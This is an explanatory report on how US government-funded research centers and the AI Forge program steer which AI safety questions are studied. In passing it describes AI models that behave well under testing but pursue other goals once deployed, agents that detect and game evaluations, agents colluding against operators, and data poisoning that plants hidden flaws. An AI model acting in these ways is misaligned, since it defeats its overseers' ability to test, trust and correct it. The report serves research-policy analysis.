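# How government-funded research centers shape which AI safety questions get studied

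## What these centers are and what it means to widen or narrow an agenda

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Companies, charities, universities and governments all pay for it. In the United States, about a sixth of federal research money goes to institutions with a long-term tie to one agency. A contractor runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) on an agency's behalf. A university affiliated research center (UARC) sits inside a university and serves the Defense Department. Agencies also fund looser consortia of universities. A center's sponsor is the agency that pays for it and sets or approves its work.

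Sponsors provide mission funding, which is money for research that serves the agency's own purpose rather than for questions researchers choose. A sponsor with unusual needs may fund AI safety questions that nobody else would. It may also draw researchers away from questions that aren't useful to it.

### Federally funded research and development centers

The model dates from the Second World War, when the US government needed scientists for work on radar and the atomic bomb. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a background report for Congress, traces the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge laboratories to the bomb project. Officials believed then, as many do now, that the civil service was too rigid to recruit and keep technical talent. A contractor is exempt from many of the federal limits on pay and hiring. The arrangement continued after the war. The Air Force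 created RAND in 1947, and MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a primer from a nonprofit that runs such centers itself, describes RAND as the first of the kind. Lincoln Laboratory grew out of MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory in 1951.

Until 1967 the government called these bodies federal contract research centers. A White House science council gave them their present name in a memorandum of 1 November that year, which also set tests for qualifying. The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, kept by the National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), includes these tests. A center had to perform or manage research under the "direct monitorship" of the government. At least 70% of its money had to come from federal sources, usually from one agency, and the relationship had to last about five years or more. Organizations that mainly did routine testing, production or mapping did not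 qualify.

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal purchasing code, now governs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. It gets more access to government data, employees and facilities than an ordinary contractor does, including access to data that belongs to other companies. In exchange, it must be objective and independent, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency. A university, a consortium of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may operate one.

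A rewrite of the code, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), moves the rule to a new Subpart 35.4 and keeps most of its substance. Several provisions in both versions bear directly on research agendas:

- Agencies may use contracts only to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. When the main purpose is to support research for some other public end, they should use grants.
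- All work at an FFRDC must fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency.
- A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must examine whether the need still exists.
- If the sponsor's need has gone and no other agency takes the center over, the center must close.

Legally, an FFRDC's questions start from a need that an agency has defined. The center is still free to reach unwelcome answers, but this arrangement gives its staff no clear right to keep studying a question after the agency loses interest in it.

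FFRDCs come in three types, which the Defense Department defined and the National Science Foundation adopted. Of the current 41, 26 are research and development laboratories, which develop and prototype new technology. Ten are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy. Five are system engineering and integration centers, which help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems. DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute as laboratories, three RAND divisions as study centers, and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center as a systems engineering center. A center's type probably affects which AI safety questions it can take on. For example, a laboratory can invent a new way to test AI models, while a study center is better placed to advise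 an agency on whether to rely on a model.

Twelve agencies sponsor or co-sponsor the 41 centers, down from a peak of 74 centers in 1969, according to MITRE. The share of federally funded research and development that FFRDCs perform has grown, however, from 5% in fiscal 1953 to 12% in 1988 and 17% in 2024, by Gallo's figures. In fiscal 2025 they spent $31.8 billion, 98.4% of it federal money, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The Department of Energy supplied 58.0% of the federal money and the Defense Department 22.6%. The two biggest spenders were the nuclear weapons laboratories at Sandia ($4.7 billion) and Los Alamos ($4.1 billion). Some of the recent growth comes from a change in what is counted. In 2024 Idaho National Laboratory began to count nearly all its work as research, which partly explains why its reported total rose by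 $963.9 million in a year.

These totals give no figure for AI safety because NCSES breaks the spending down by funder, type of research and type of cost, not by subject. They do show a shift toward applied research. Gallo reports that basic research fell from 38% of federally funded work at FFRDCs in fiscal 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. Spending on basic research can grow even as its share falls, so these figures alone do not establish that any basic question lost money.

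### UARCs and university consortia

A UARC has the same kind of long-term tie to a sponsor, but it is based at a university and its sponsor is always part of the Defense Department. There are 15. Some are as old as any FFRDC. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins dates from 1942, although the department created the UARC category only in 1996. The newest, at Howard University, opened in 2023 and works on tactical autonomy for the Air Force. DoD's *Engagement Guide* (2013) defines a UARC as a university research organization that maintains a capability the department considers essential and receives, on average, more than $6 million a year in contracts awarded without competition. In fiscal 2023, federal commitments to individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

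No statute defines UARCs. They are based on Defense Department policy, while FFRDCs are based on the acquisition code. A UARC must also include education in its mission. The most important difference for research agendas is the freedom to compete. An FFRDC may not bid against other organizations for federal contracts, except for the contract to operate an FFRDC. A UARC may compete for science and technology work unless its own contract forbids it, though it generally may not compete with industry for development or production work that draws on expertise it built with funding awarded without competition. A UARC therefore has more ways to find a second customer who wants a different question studied.

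It is less clear whether sponsors oversee UARCs more loosely than FFRDCs. Gallo, following Congress's audit office, writes that an FFRDC's sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, while a UARC's sponsor oversees policy and contracts. But DoD's own page lists approving all work among the duties of a UARC's sponsor too.

A university consortium can be a group of universities that jointly operates an FFRDC, or a network whose members compete for projects under a common program. The main AI safety example, AI Forge, is the second kind. It is a joint effort of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation and a federal AI standards center, and it funds university teams to work on making AI systems understandable, controllable and resistant to attack. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's web platform,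 lists 129 participating institutions. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the awards. Each lasts 12 months, much less than the renewable five-year agreements of the standing centers.

FFRDCs and UARCs may not take part, even if the university that runs them does. A professor on MIT's campus can apply, for example, but a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, cannot.

### AI assurance and alignment research

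Much of these institutions' work on AI safety is called AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in a stated use. For example, an official deciding whether to deploy a model that labels drone footage might want to know how often it mistakes a bus for a truck in rain after the latest software update. The term can also be used more broadly. When FAS, a US science policy group, proposed a federal research consortium on "AI assurance and security" in 2025, it included hardware security and preparation for a world with many advanced AI agents.

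Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds such work. The institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope of that work by two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

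Alignment and assurance overlap in a challenge that *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's program guide for applicants, calls verifiable steerability. DARPA starts from two standard alignment problems. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. In goal misgeneralization, something a model learned works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants tests that provide verifiable evidence that a model adheres to its operator's intent. A team that took up the challenge would have to do alignment research to build such a model and assurance work to produce the evidence.

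The guide's next challenge concerns provenance. DARPA wants a verifiable record of a system's history from training to deployment, so that an official can learn exactly what is running, which parts a human wrote and what has changed since the last version. This assurance work is clearly useful, but a model with a flawless record of its components could still pursue the wrong goal.

Alignment research includes work on systems that nobody has built and that therefore have no stated use to certify. UK AISI's alignment team focuses on AI that autonomously pursues a harmful course of action outside human control, and it holds that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence. The team still plans its research with a tool from assurance, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. It sketches these arguments and looks for gaps in them.

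Program headings are a poor guide to whether an agenda has widened or narrowed. DARPA's first list of challenges put the evaluation of AI systems that surpass human experts in science under interpretability. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes the second cycle, which puts verifying such systems' output under a new fourth heading, AI assurance. Alignment researchers call much the same problem scalable oversight. Counting projects by heading could show a gain for assurance and a loss for interpretability when the question had mostly just been relabeled.

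### Adding questions and displacing them

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 in each of five areas, and a government program favors one area. The program can create 25 new posts there or draw five people from each of the other four areas.

| | Favored area | Each of the other four | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 20 people (20%) | 20 people (20%) | 100 people |
| Program adds 25 posts | 45 people (36%) | 20 people (16%) | 125 people |
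| Program draws 5 from each other area | 40 people (40%) | 15 people (15%) | 100 people |

The favored area's share rises by a similar amount whether posts are added or transferred, so shares alone barely distinguish the two cases. But the transfers take a quarter of the researchers from each of the other areas, while the added posts take none. The transfers cause displacement, which means that work on one question stops because the people or money moved to another. If nobody had been working in the favored area, the 25 new posts would clearly have widened the field by adding a question to those it covers.

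Narrowing in shares alone is the milder kind, but a smaller share can later lead to a loss of people, because conference slots and faculty jobs are limited and students tend to go where the jobs are. If either kind goes far enough, it can end in agenda capture, where a funder's interests determine which questions a center or a field studies, even if researchers remain free to answer them as they see fit.

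The table compares the field with its own past. Judging the program requires comparing the field with what it would have been without the program, and this can reverse the conclusion. If the government would otherwise have spent the money for the 25 added posts on open grants, spread evenly, every area would have grown to 25 people. The four neglected areas have 20, so each is five short of where it would have been, although nobody left. In the case of the transfers, if the five people who moved out of each of the four areas were about to quit for product work at a company, those areas would have fallen to 15 anyway. The program would then have kept 20 researchers in the field without making those areas any smaller than they would have been.

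Nobody can observe what researchers would have studied without a center, so a claim that the center widened or narrowed the agenda needs a comparison group, or at least a record of what the same people worked on before.

DARPA's case for AI Forge draws on both ideas. It argues that national security poses problems with no immediate commercial payoff, which industry has underfunded and under-explored, and that the program will complement commercial work without duplicating it. Here DARPA is claiming that the program will add questions. But DARPA also expects the program to help steer the broader AI community toward capabilities that national security requires, which would mean redirecting people from their current work.

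The terms of the awards allow for both. A university may spend the money on stipends for students and salaries for postdoctoral researchers, some of whom might otherwise have left research. It may also spend it on faculty time, and according to GovSignals, a project's lead researcher must commit at least 20% of their effort over the 12 months. The budget can cover release from teaching, in which case other research loses nothing directly, but the professor's time might instead come from another safety project.

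## How a sponsor's need becomes a center's work program

Professors propose projects to get AI Forge money, whereas researchers at a standing center are more often assigned them. A government office with a problem and a budget describes the work it wants, and a senior official decides whether the center may take it on. This process is easiest to follow at the Defense Department's ten FFRDCs, because the department publishes detailed rules for each step.

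### The sponsoring agreement

Under *DoD Instruction 5000.77* (2018), every defense FFRDC has a primary sponsor, the senior official responsible for how the Department of Defense uses the center. The primary sponsor signs a sponsoring agreement with the organization that runs the center. MITRE describes this agreement as the center's operating charter. The agreement's core statement matters most for research agendas. It defines the center's purpose, mission, capabilities and areas of expertise, and the center may perform only tasks consistent with it, known as "core work".

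The Energy Department has a simpler arrangement. Under *Sponsoring agreements*, a clause in its purchasing rules, the contract to run a laboratory is itself the sponsoring agreement, and the contract's statement of work defines the laboratory's mission.

A broad core statement can cover a new topic without being amended. Testing AI software for defects would clearly fit the mission of a center for software engineering. Studying whether a model might deceive its developers could fit too, but someone would have to argue that it does.

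Sponsors can also revise the statement. Before renewing an agreement, the primary sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review, which can recommend changes to the center's areas of expertise. The reviewers identify the known programs that need the center, along with the types of task and amount of effort required. This probably favors the needs of existing programs. For example, an agency that doesn't yet use AI agents has no program office to report that it needs help controlling them.

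The department can't found a new FFRDC to work on a new problem, because Congress has forbidden new centers in every annual defense spending bill since 1993, Gallo reports. The ban also rules out a consortium of existing centers. A draft bill for fiscal 2027 from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would keep the ban. The newest of the ten defense FFRDCs date from 1984, so any AI safety work at these centers has to fit the mission of an institution older than the field. The ban doesn't cover UARCs, and the department has added three since 2017, including the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland.

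### From a request to a task order

The office that needs the work and pays for it is the work sponsor. Suppose an Air Force office plans to buy a model that labels drone footage, and wants to know how often the model makes mistakes in bad weather. It must write a project description that covers:

- the objective and the research design
- the method of analysis
- the deliverables and the schedule
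- the estimated cost and the staff time

The sponsor must also justify giving the work to an FFRDC instead of another source. This requirement favors neglected questions, since a company that can already do the job should normally get it. Critics who accuse FFRDCs of mission creep make the same point. Gallo cites a 1995 task force that warned the energy laboratories against expanding into areas that other researchers already handled well. However, an FFRDC can meet the requirement without studying anything new to the field, for example if it has access to classified footage that a university lacks.

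The office may talk to the center's staff while it drafts the description, which is probably the staff's best chance to shape the question. For example, the staff might persuade the office to repeat the tests after each software update. The office may also consult several FFRDCs before choosing one, but it can't pass one center's ideas to another without written consent.

An alignment question is harder to fit into this form. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model much more capable than today's could behave well during testing and then pursue other goals once deployed. Under the rules, requirements must be "clear and well defined", but nobody has the model, and no office is about to buy it. A work sponsor could instead commission an experiment on an existing model that developers had trained to behave this way. The experiment could be valuable, but its results might not hold for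 the more capable model.

The primary sponsor must then approve the project before it goes on contract. This applies to all work at the center, including work for intelligence agencies and departments other than Defense. The primary sponsor checks that the project is appropriate for an FFRDC and consistent with the center's expertise. Work for another department must also not harm the center's defense work.

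According to DoD, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. These are among the centers best placed to do technical work on AI. If the Under Secretary's office saw little value in a line of AI safety research, a researcher couldn't get around that by moving from one of the three to another. RAND's three defense centers have separate sponsors in the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's acquisition office.

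Once the primary sponsor approves, the government issues a task order. Lincoln Laboratory, for example, works under a contract that limits the quantity of work but doesn't fix it in advance. The government adds task orders to the contract as sponsors approve and fund new projects, according to GAO's *Defense Laboratory Authorities*, a 2018 report from Congress's audit office. Sponsors of individual projects decide whether to return to a center based on how well they think it performed. GAO sees this as an incentive to do good work. It also gives a center a reason to prefer questions that let it produce results the sponsor will recognize as a success.

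The primary sponsor meets each year with the center and its main customers to review the past year and the plan for the next one, and then issues guidance. The rules require an annual assessment of the work's technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness.

A sponsor can fund a center's research as a whole instead of buying it one project at a time. The National Security Agency has an FFRDC whose customers include the agency's mathematics and code-breaking groups, and the center's work "is not organized around individual projects," according to a GAO fact sheet. In 2016 the agency awarded a contract worth about $713 million over nearly ten years. An agency that wanted a permanent group of AI safety researchers, free to follow a problem for a decade, could use the same kind of contract.

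At the energy laboratories, the process depends on the type of work. GAO found that for early-stage science, sponsors typically issue calls for proposals to the laboratories, and teams of scientists compete on merit. This gives researchers more say in the research question than a defense task order does, although the sponsor still chooses the subject of the call. For later-stage nuclear weapons technology, the sponsor and the laboratory first agree on objectives and deliverables.

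### How UARCs get their work

UARCs have more routes to funding than FFRDCs, though it is unclear whether sponsors' formal oversight of them is looser. The Department of Defense's 2010 management plan for UARCs separates the primary sponsor from the "tasking activity", which needs and pays for the work, and from the "contracting activity", which awards the contract. A single UARC can have several contracting activities, so it can receive work through more than one part of the department.

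A UARC can work far outside its sponsor's business. The Navy sponsors the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but the laboratory also works with NASA on major space missions. ARLIS starts with a narrower focus because its primary sponsor is the department's intelligence chief. Questions about whether analysts can trust an AI system's judgment would fit easily there.

UARCs also escape the limit on staff time that Congress places on defense FFRDCs.

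### The cap on staff years

Congress limits how much technical work the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs each year. The limit is in staff years of technical effort, each nominally 1,810 hours of paid work by researchers, engineers, analysts and consultants. DoD gives the ceiling as 6,053 staff years, including 1,148 for the study and analysis centers, and says sponsors' requests traditionally far exceed that ceiling.

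The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering divides the total among the primary sponsors. Each sponsor ranks the requests for its own centers and is supposed to phase out older work to make room for new priorities. Staff years expire if nobody has funded them by the end of the fiscal year.

Congress introduced the cap because it worried that the department was using FFRDCs inefficiently. Supporters expect the cap to force sponsors to set priorities and keep the centers to suitable work. Software Engineering Institute officials told GAO that they turn down many defense programs' requests because of the cap. Pentagon officials told GAO that they have to defer work to later years because they have no other legal way to get it done. According to Gallo, the Defense Business Board, an advisory board of business leaders, questioned in 2016 how rigorously the department allocates the staff years.

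Under a binding cap, a new defense project at an FFRDC takes staff time from another defense project, which may not be AI safety research. If a sponsor gives up ten staff years of radar work to make room for AI testing, AI safety gains ten staff years. The risk to the AI safety agenda is greater when the same few specialists could work on either an urgent test or a slower question about alignment. The urgent test has a customer with a deadline, so a sponsor would usually have good reason to put it first.

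The cap doesn't include work for agencies outside the Defense Department, so a civilian agency with money for AI safety research wouldn't have to wait for a share of the defense staff years, though it would still need the primary sponsor's approval. Work that intelligence programs pay for has separate limits. The National Security Agency's center had a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars but used only six defense staff years in fiscal 2021, presumably because intelligence money paid for nearly everything else.

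The U.S. House of Representatives' draft bill would set the cap in dollars instead of staff years, allowing $3.03 billion for technical staff costs, including $484 million for the study centers. If the department still bought 6,053 staff years, that would come to about $500,000 for each. The change could matter for AI because a highly paid machine learning researcher would use up more of a dollar cap than a junior analyst, whereas both count equally toward a cap on staff years. The effect may be modest, since the department already attaches a spending limit to each center's share of staff years.

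### Discretionary research

Centers can also use a set-aside share of their budget for discretionary research, which their own staff propose and no customer has requested. Under the rules for defense FFRDCs, this is called independent research and means exploratory work on topics of actual or potential interest to the department. The primary sponsor must know about the work but doesn't explicitly direct it.

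The energy laboratories call their version laboratory-directed research and development. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) counts 2,648 projects at 17 laboratories, costing $1.01 billion in total, or 4.25% of the laboratories' cost base. The average project cost about $380,000 that year, perhaps enough for one or two full-time researchers.

The laboratories have had discretion over some of their work since they were founded. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran them after the war, allowed this so that they could keep good scientists and respond quickly to new developments. The Department of Energy formalized the practice in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

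Laboratories raise the money through an overhead charge on their work, including work for other agencies. In December 2025 Congress wrote a ceiling of 6% into the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025). The rates vary widely below it:

| Laboratory | Discretionary spending, fiscal 2025 | Share of cost base | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 |
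| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 |
| Lawrence Livermore | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 |
| Oak Ridge | $65.4 million | 3.07% | 217 |
| Fermilab | $3.0 million | 0.74% | 28 |

The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, account for two-thirds of the money. Their researchers have the most freedom to start new projects, but they also work closest to a military mission.

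This freedom is limited, because the department reviews every proposed project and must agree to it before work starts. The laboratories also check that their projects are relevant to the missions of the customers who paid the overhead, which they group as defense, non-defense and homeland security. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the program's goals include supporting high-risk research and preparing for the department's future missions. An AI safety project could qualify on either ground without an existing customer, as long as somebody could connect it to a mission.

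At least once, a center has begun new work before its sponsor funded it. Officials at the Applied Physics Laboratory told GAO that they began research on advanced naval defense technologies because adversary countries were developing similar ones. The Navy started funding the work only after the laboratory found a way to reduce the Navy's risk.

This is a single case, reported by the laboratory that benefited. The subject was always close to the Navy's interests, so the Navy might have asked for the same research a few years later. Discretionary money helped the laboratory start early, but the work grew only once a sponsor adopted it. An alignment project that began the same way would also need a sponsor when its initial funding ran out.

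### The shift from basic to applied work

Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular use in view, applied research seeks knowledge for a specific purpose, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. The basic share of federally funded FFRDC work fell from 38% in fiscal 2007 to 21% in 2024, but the yearly figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Total and federally financed R&D expenditures* complicate the idea of a long shift away from open-ended questions.

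| Fiscal year | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $5.2 billion (38.4%) | $3.3 billion (24.7%) | $4.3 billion (32.2%) |
| 2012 | $6.0 billion (33.6%) | $5.2 billion (29.1%) | $6.7 billion (37.2%) |
| 2013 | $4.1 billion (23.6%) | $6.6 billion (38.4%) | $6.6 billion (38.0%) |
| 2018 | $4.1 billion (19.7%) | $8.2 billion (39.5%) | $8.5 billion (40.8%) |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion (20.8%) | $12.3 billion (39.1%) | $12.6 billion (40.1%) |

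The 2007 shares don't add up to 100% because one institution couldn't separate its applied research from its development.

More than half of the fall in basic research's share of spending happened between 2012 and 2013, when basic research lost $1.9 billion and applied research gained $1.4 billion, while total spending fell by only 3%. So many scientists seem unlikely to have changed their work within a year. More plausibly, one or more large laboratories started to classify the same work differently. Excluding that year, the basic share fell by about eight percentage points between 2007 and 2024.

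The centers' administrators assign these categories themselves, and some appear to use rules of thumb rather than count individual projects. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' breakdown by center for fiscal 2025, Los Alamos reports exactly 8% basic research, 91% applied research and 1% development. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory reports exactly 10%, 10% and 80%.

Since 2015, spending on basic research at FFRDCs has grown by about 22% after inflation, using the price adjustment in NCSES's spending series. Total federally funded research at the centers grew by about 31%, so the share going to basic research fell slightly. This suggests a moderate shift toward applied work and development, but there is little reason to think that sponsors have recently been cutting basic research overall.

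### What the spending mix means for AI assurance

The averages don't show the large difference between defense and energy centers. The following table gives the mix of federally funded research in fiscal 2025 at some of the FFRDCs best placed to work on AI assurance.

| Center | Sponsor | Total | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | Defense | $157 million | 2.7% | 3.2% | 94.1% |
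| Lincoln Laboratory | Defense | $1,491 million | 0.8% | 40.8% | 58.4% |
| MITRE's National Security Engineering Center | Defense | $1,494 million | 0% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| RAND's three defense centers | Defense | $180 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Oak Ridge | Energy | $2,259 million | 46.8% | 53.2% | 0% |

The Applied Physics Laboratory and ARLIS don't appear because the survey covers only FFRDCs.

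The ten defense FFRDCs together spent about $63 million on basic research, roughly 1% of their federally funded total. A defense center can easily find money to test a model that an agency intends to buy, or to advise a commander on when to rely on it. It has much less money for questions such as why training sometimes gives a model goals that its developers didn't intend. A sponsor could still fund some of that research as applied work if it saw a use for it.

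A list of public AI reports would understate what defense FFRDCs do with this money, because they send most of their results to a department repository and their sponsoring agreements provide for review before publication.

Oak Ridge has far more money for basic research, over $1 billion, but that covers every field the laboratory works in, including the study of materials with neutron beams. Its $65 million discretionary program is a more realistic source of funding for an AI safety question that no sponsor has yet asked, though a proposal to study that question would compete with proposals from all of the laboratory's other sciences.

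## How calls for proposals steer university researchers

The funder chooses the research questions in a call for proposals, though professors decide whether to respond. AI Forge is a useful example because its sponsors have published their questions and most of their selection rules. DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched it on 1 June 2026 with a list of 15 research challenges.

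### Who wrote the AI Forge challenges

The White House chose the research subjects first. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (why AI systems behave as they do), AI control (how to make systems reliably do what people intend), and adversarial robustness (how well a system keeps working properly under attack). Outside groups could try to influence the plan, as FAS did when it asked the government to make AI assurance and security research a priority in it.

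In January 2026 the program held a workshop to turn these subjects into specific challenges. Participants included eight frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on the challenges. It doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities will do the research.

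NSF helped guide the drafting, so academic science had some representation, but its interest in the program isn't purely academic. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate involved, described AI Forge as linking companies' advances and universities' talent with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community", according to NSF.

DARPA published its request to universities on the day it released the challenges. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave them three weeks to describe their staff, facilities and past work in the three areas. Universities had to rank the areas by interest. DARPA also asked about their partnerships with defense contractors and whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, but it didn't ask which questions it had missed. DARPA reports that it received nearly 130 responses.

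The companies' role continues after the workshop. DARPA told universities that it would share their responses with outside advisers, including the companies' national security representatives once they join the program's forum. It also offers companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. A company that helps decide how agencies verify AI has an interest in tests that its own models can pass. But the companies also know a lot about how their models fail, so a list written without them might have missed important problems.

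DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months, and the second list is already out. The version on GovSignals' site has nine challenges, down from 15. One new title covers controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own, which the first list mentioned only as an example within a broader challenge. No title mentions corrupted training data, groups of AI agents or systems that keep learning after deployment, each of which had its own challenge in June. Broader challenges, such as preserving a mission against adversaries who adapt, may still cover these topics.

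Frequent revision makes sense in a field that moves this fast, and it lets the sponsors correct mistakes. But it also makes building a career around one of the challenges risky for a researcher, because a doctorate takes about five years and there would be ten revisions in that time at this pace.

### From an abstract to an award

Universities screen research ideas before they reach the program. In the first cycle, each university could submit only one abstract, on one challenge. If it sent more, only the first one that met the rules counted. DARPA's request for information had a similar limit and prohibited submissions from individual faculty members. CU Boulder told its researchers in *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* that a coordination team would review their material, with no guarantee that the final response would include it.

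The limit on proposals per university gives Dakota State University as many chances as MIT, so it should spread the opportunity widely. But a university with five strong AI safety groups has to choose between them. Its administrators would presumably favor the proposal most likely to win, which is probably one that follows the published challenge closely. They could reject a more unusual idea before anybody at DARPA reads it. However, a researcher can also join another university's team without using up their own university's place.

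The abstract can be up to five pages long. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the awards, passes it to the AI Forge Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day. The council chooses the winners after the pitches, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning team's university. The teams later demonstrate their results to the same council.

GovSignals doesn't name the council's members, but it lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge. All except NSF and CAISI are defense or intelligence bodies. NSF normally asks outside scientists to review proposals. AI Forge also has a technical review, but the council makes the decisions.

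In June, DARPA estimated that it would make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million for 12 months of work, including labor and overhead. Even ten awards a year would leave most of the 129 participating institutions without one. Many more researchers will therefore shape an idea to fit the challenges than will be paid to pursue it.

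Several conditions affect who applies:

- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use and modify them. DARPA told universities that couldn't accept shared intellectual property not to respond.
- FFRDCs and UARCs can't take part even as subcontractors.
- Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

Excluding FFRDCs and UARCs keeps the money for researchers who don't already have a long-term government sponsor, but it leaves out people who have seen how agencies use AI and who may have access to government data. The exclusion is also slightly odd given the June request, in which DARPA asked universities about their agreements with UARCs as a source of engineering capacity.

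The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but at that time the program's site showed no active projects or published outcomes. The evidence about AI Forge therefore shows what the sponsors asked for, but not yet what researchers did in response.

### Which questions an alignment researcher would have chosen

One way to judge the first list is to ask which of the 15 challenges an alignment researcher with plenty of money and no sponsor would have chosen anyway.

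| Type of challenge | Challenges on the first list |
|---|---|
| An alignment researcher would probably have chosen it anyway (8) | Finding the internal causes of a model's behavior; automating interpretability; explaining the actions of AI agents; evaluating AI that surpasses human scientists; making models steerable; containing untrustworthy agents; predicting real-world behavior from tests; resisting corrupted training data |
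| A familiar problem, reframed for military or agency use (6) | Tracing the causes of long-running failures from outside the system; recording where a system's components came from; correcting agents during operations; defending against attackers who adapt; keeping groups of agents working under attack; benchmarks for certifying robustness |
| Takes a contested premise as settled (1) | Securing systems that keep learning after deployment |

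Some of these could reasonably go in a different row, since most of the eight in the first row also mention military uses. But the core problems in the first row are ones alignment researchers already care about.

Many interpretability methods can find features of a model associated with a decision but don't show that those features caused it. DARPA wants methods that find the causes and predict how they will behave under stress. If a model labels something in drone footage as a truck, for example, a researcher could switch off the part of the model that seems responsible and see whether the label changes. An alignment researcher might use the same method to learn whether a model is honest or has only learned to sound honest.

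The control challenges also include some central alignment concerns. DARPA notes that capable agents can learn they are being tested and game the test, and it wants evaluations that check for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. An agency can leave such questions open in a call for proposals, but would find them hard to fit into a task order.

The six reframed challenges are closer to an agency's own problems. In the challenge about groups of agents, DARPA assumes that an adversary has taken over some of them and wants the rest to complete the mission anyway. An alignment researcher might also want to know whether the agents could work together against their operators without being attacked, but that project would have to fit under another challenge. In the challenge about long-running failures, researchers must find the cause without looking inside the model. This probably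 suits an agency that rents a model from a company, but a researcher studying how training produced the failure would want to look inside.

Several challenges also require that a safeguard not reduce mission performance. DARPA accepts in places that there will be trade-offs. Still, a team that found agents are safe only when they run much more slowly would have learned something important but not met the challenge's requirements.

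DARPA goes further in its challenge on continual learning, in which a system learns directly from new data while in use, without its developers having to retrain it. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. It "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make the practice secure.

DARPA acknowledges the risks. An adversary could feed the system misleading data over a long period, gradually making it worse or planting a hidden flaw. Even without an adversary, a system that keeps changing is no longer the one that officials tested. The benefits might outweigh these risks for a system that filters out radio interference, but might not for one that helps select targets. A researcher who wanted to study where to draw that line would find that DARPA had already answered the question.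 The work it does fund could still produce relevant evidence, for example if every defense failed.

The whole program rests on a broader premise of this kind. DARPA and NSF both state the hypothesis that this research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Someone who thinks agencies are already adopting AI too quickly could welcome all eight challenges in the first row and still worry about the program's overall effect.

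### The case that AI Forge widens the agenda

The best argument for AI Forge is that it pays for work that neither companies nor universities would do alone. Some of the agencies' problems don't interest companies because too few other customers have them. For example, an agent might need to work with data at several levels of classification without leaking anything from one level to another. Some work also needs both groups. Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, argues that companies have the models and computing power while universities have the deep research.

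AI Forge backs this up with computing resources. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing and how many credits for using AI models they need. These costs don't count toward the main budget and have no fixed ceiling. Suppose a team needs $400,000 of computing to test a method on a leading model instead of a small one. An ordinary $1.5 million grant would leave $1.1 million for salaries and everything else, but under AI Forge's rules the team could keep the full $1.5 million for those costs. This could make some experiments possible that a university would otherwise have to abandon.

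How much AI Forge helps will depend on the kind of access it provides. Credits are enough to study a model's behavior from the outside, but studying the internal causes of that behavior requires access to the model's internals. DARPA promises access to frontier models but doesn't specify whether companies will allow access to the internals. If they don't, interpretability teams may have to use fully published models. They could have done that without AI Forge, although the computing power would still be useful.

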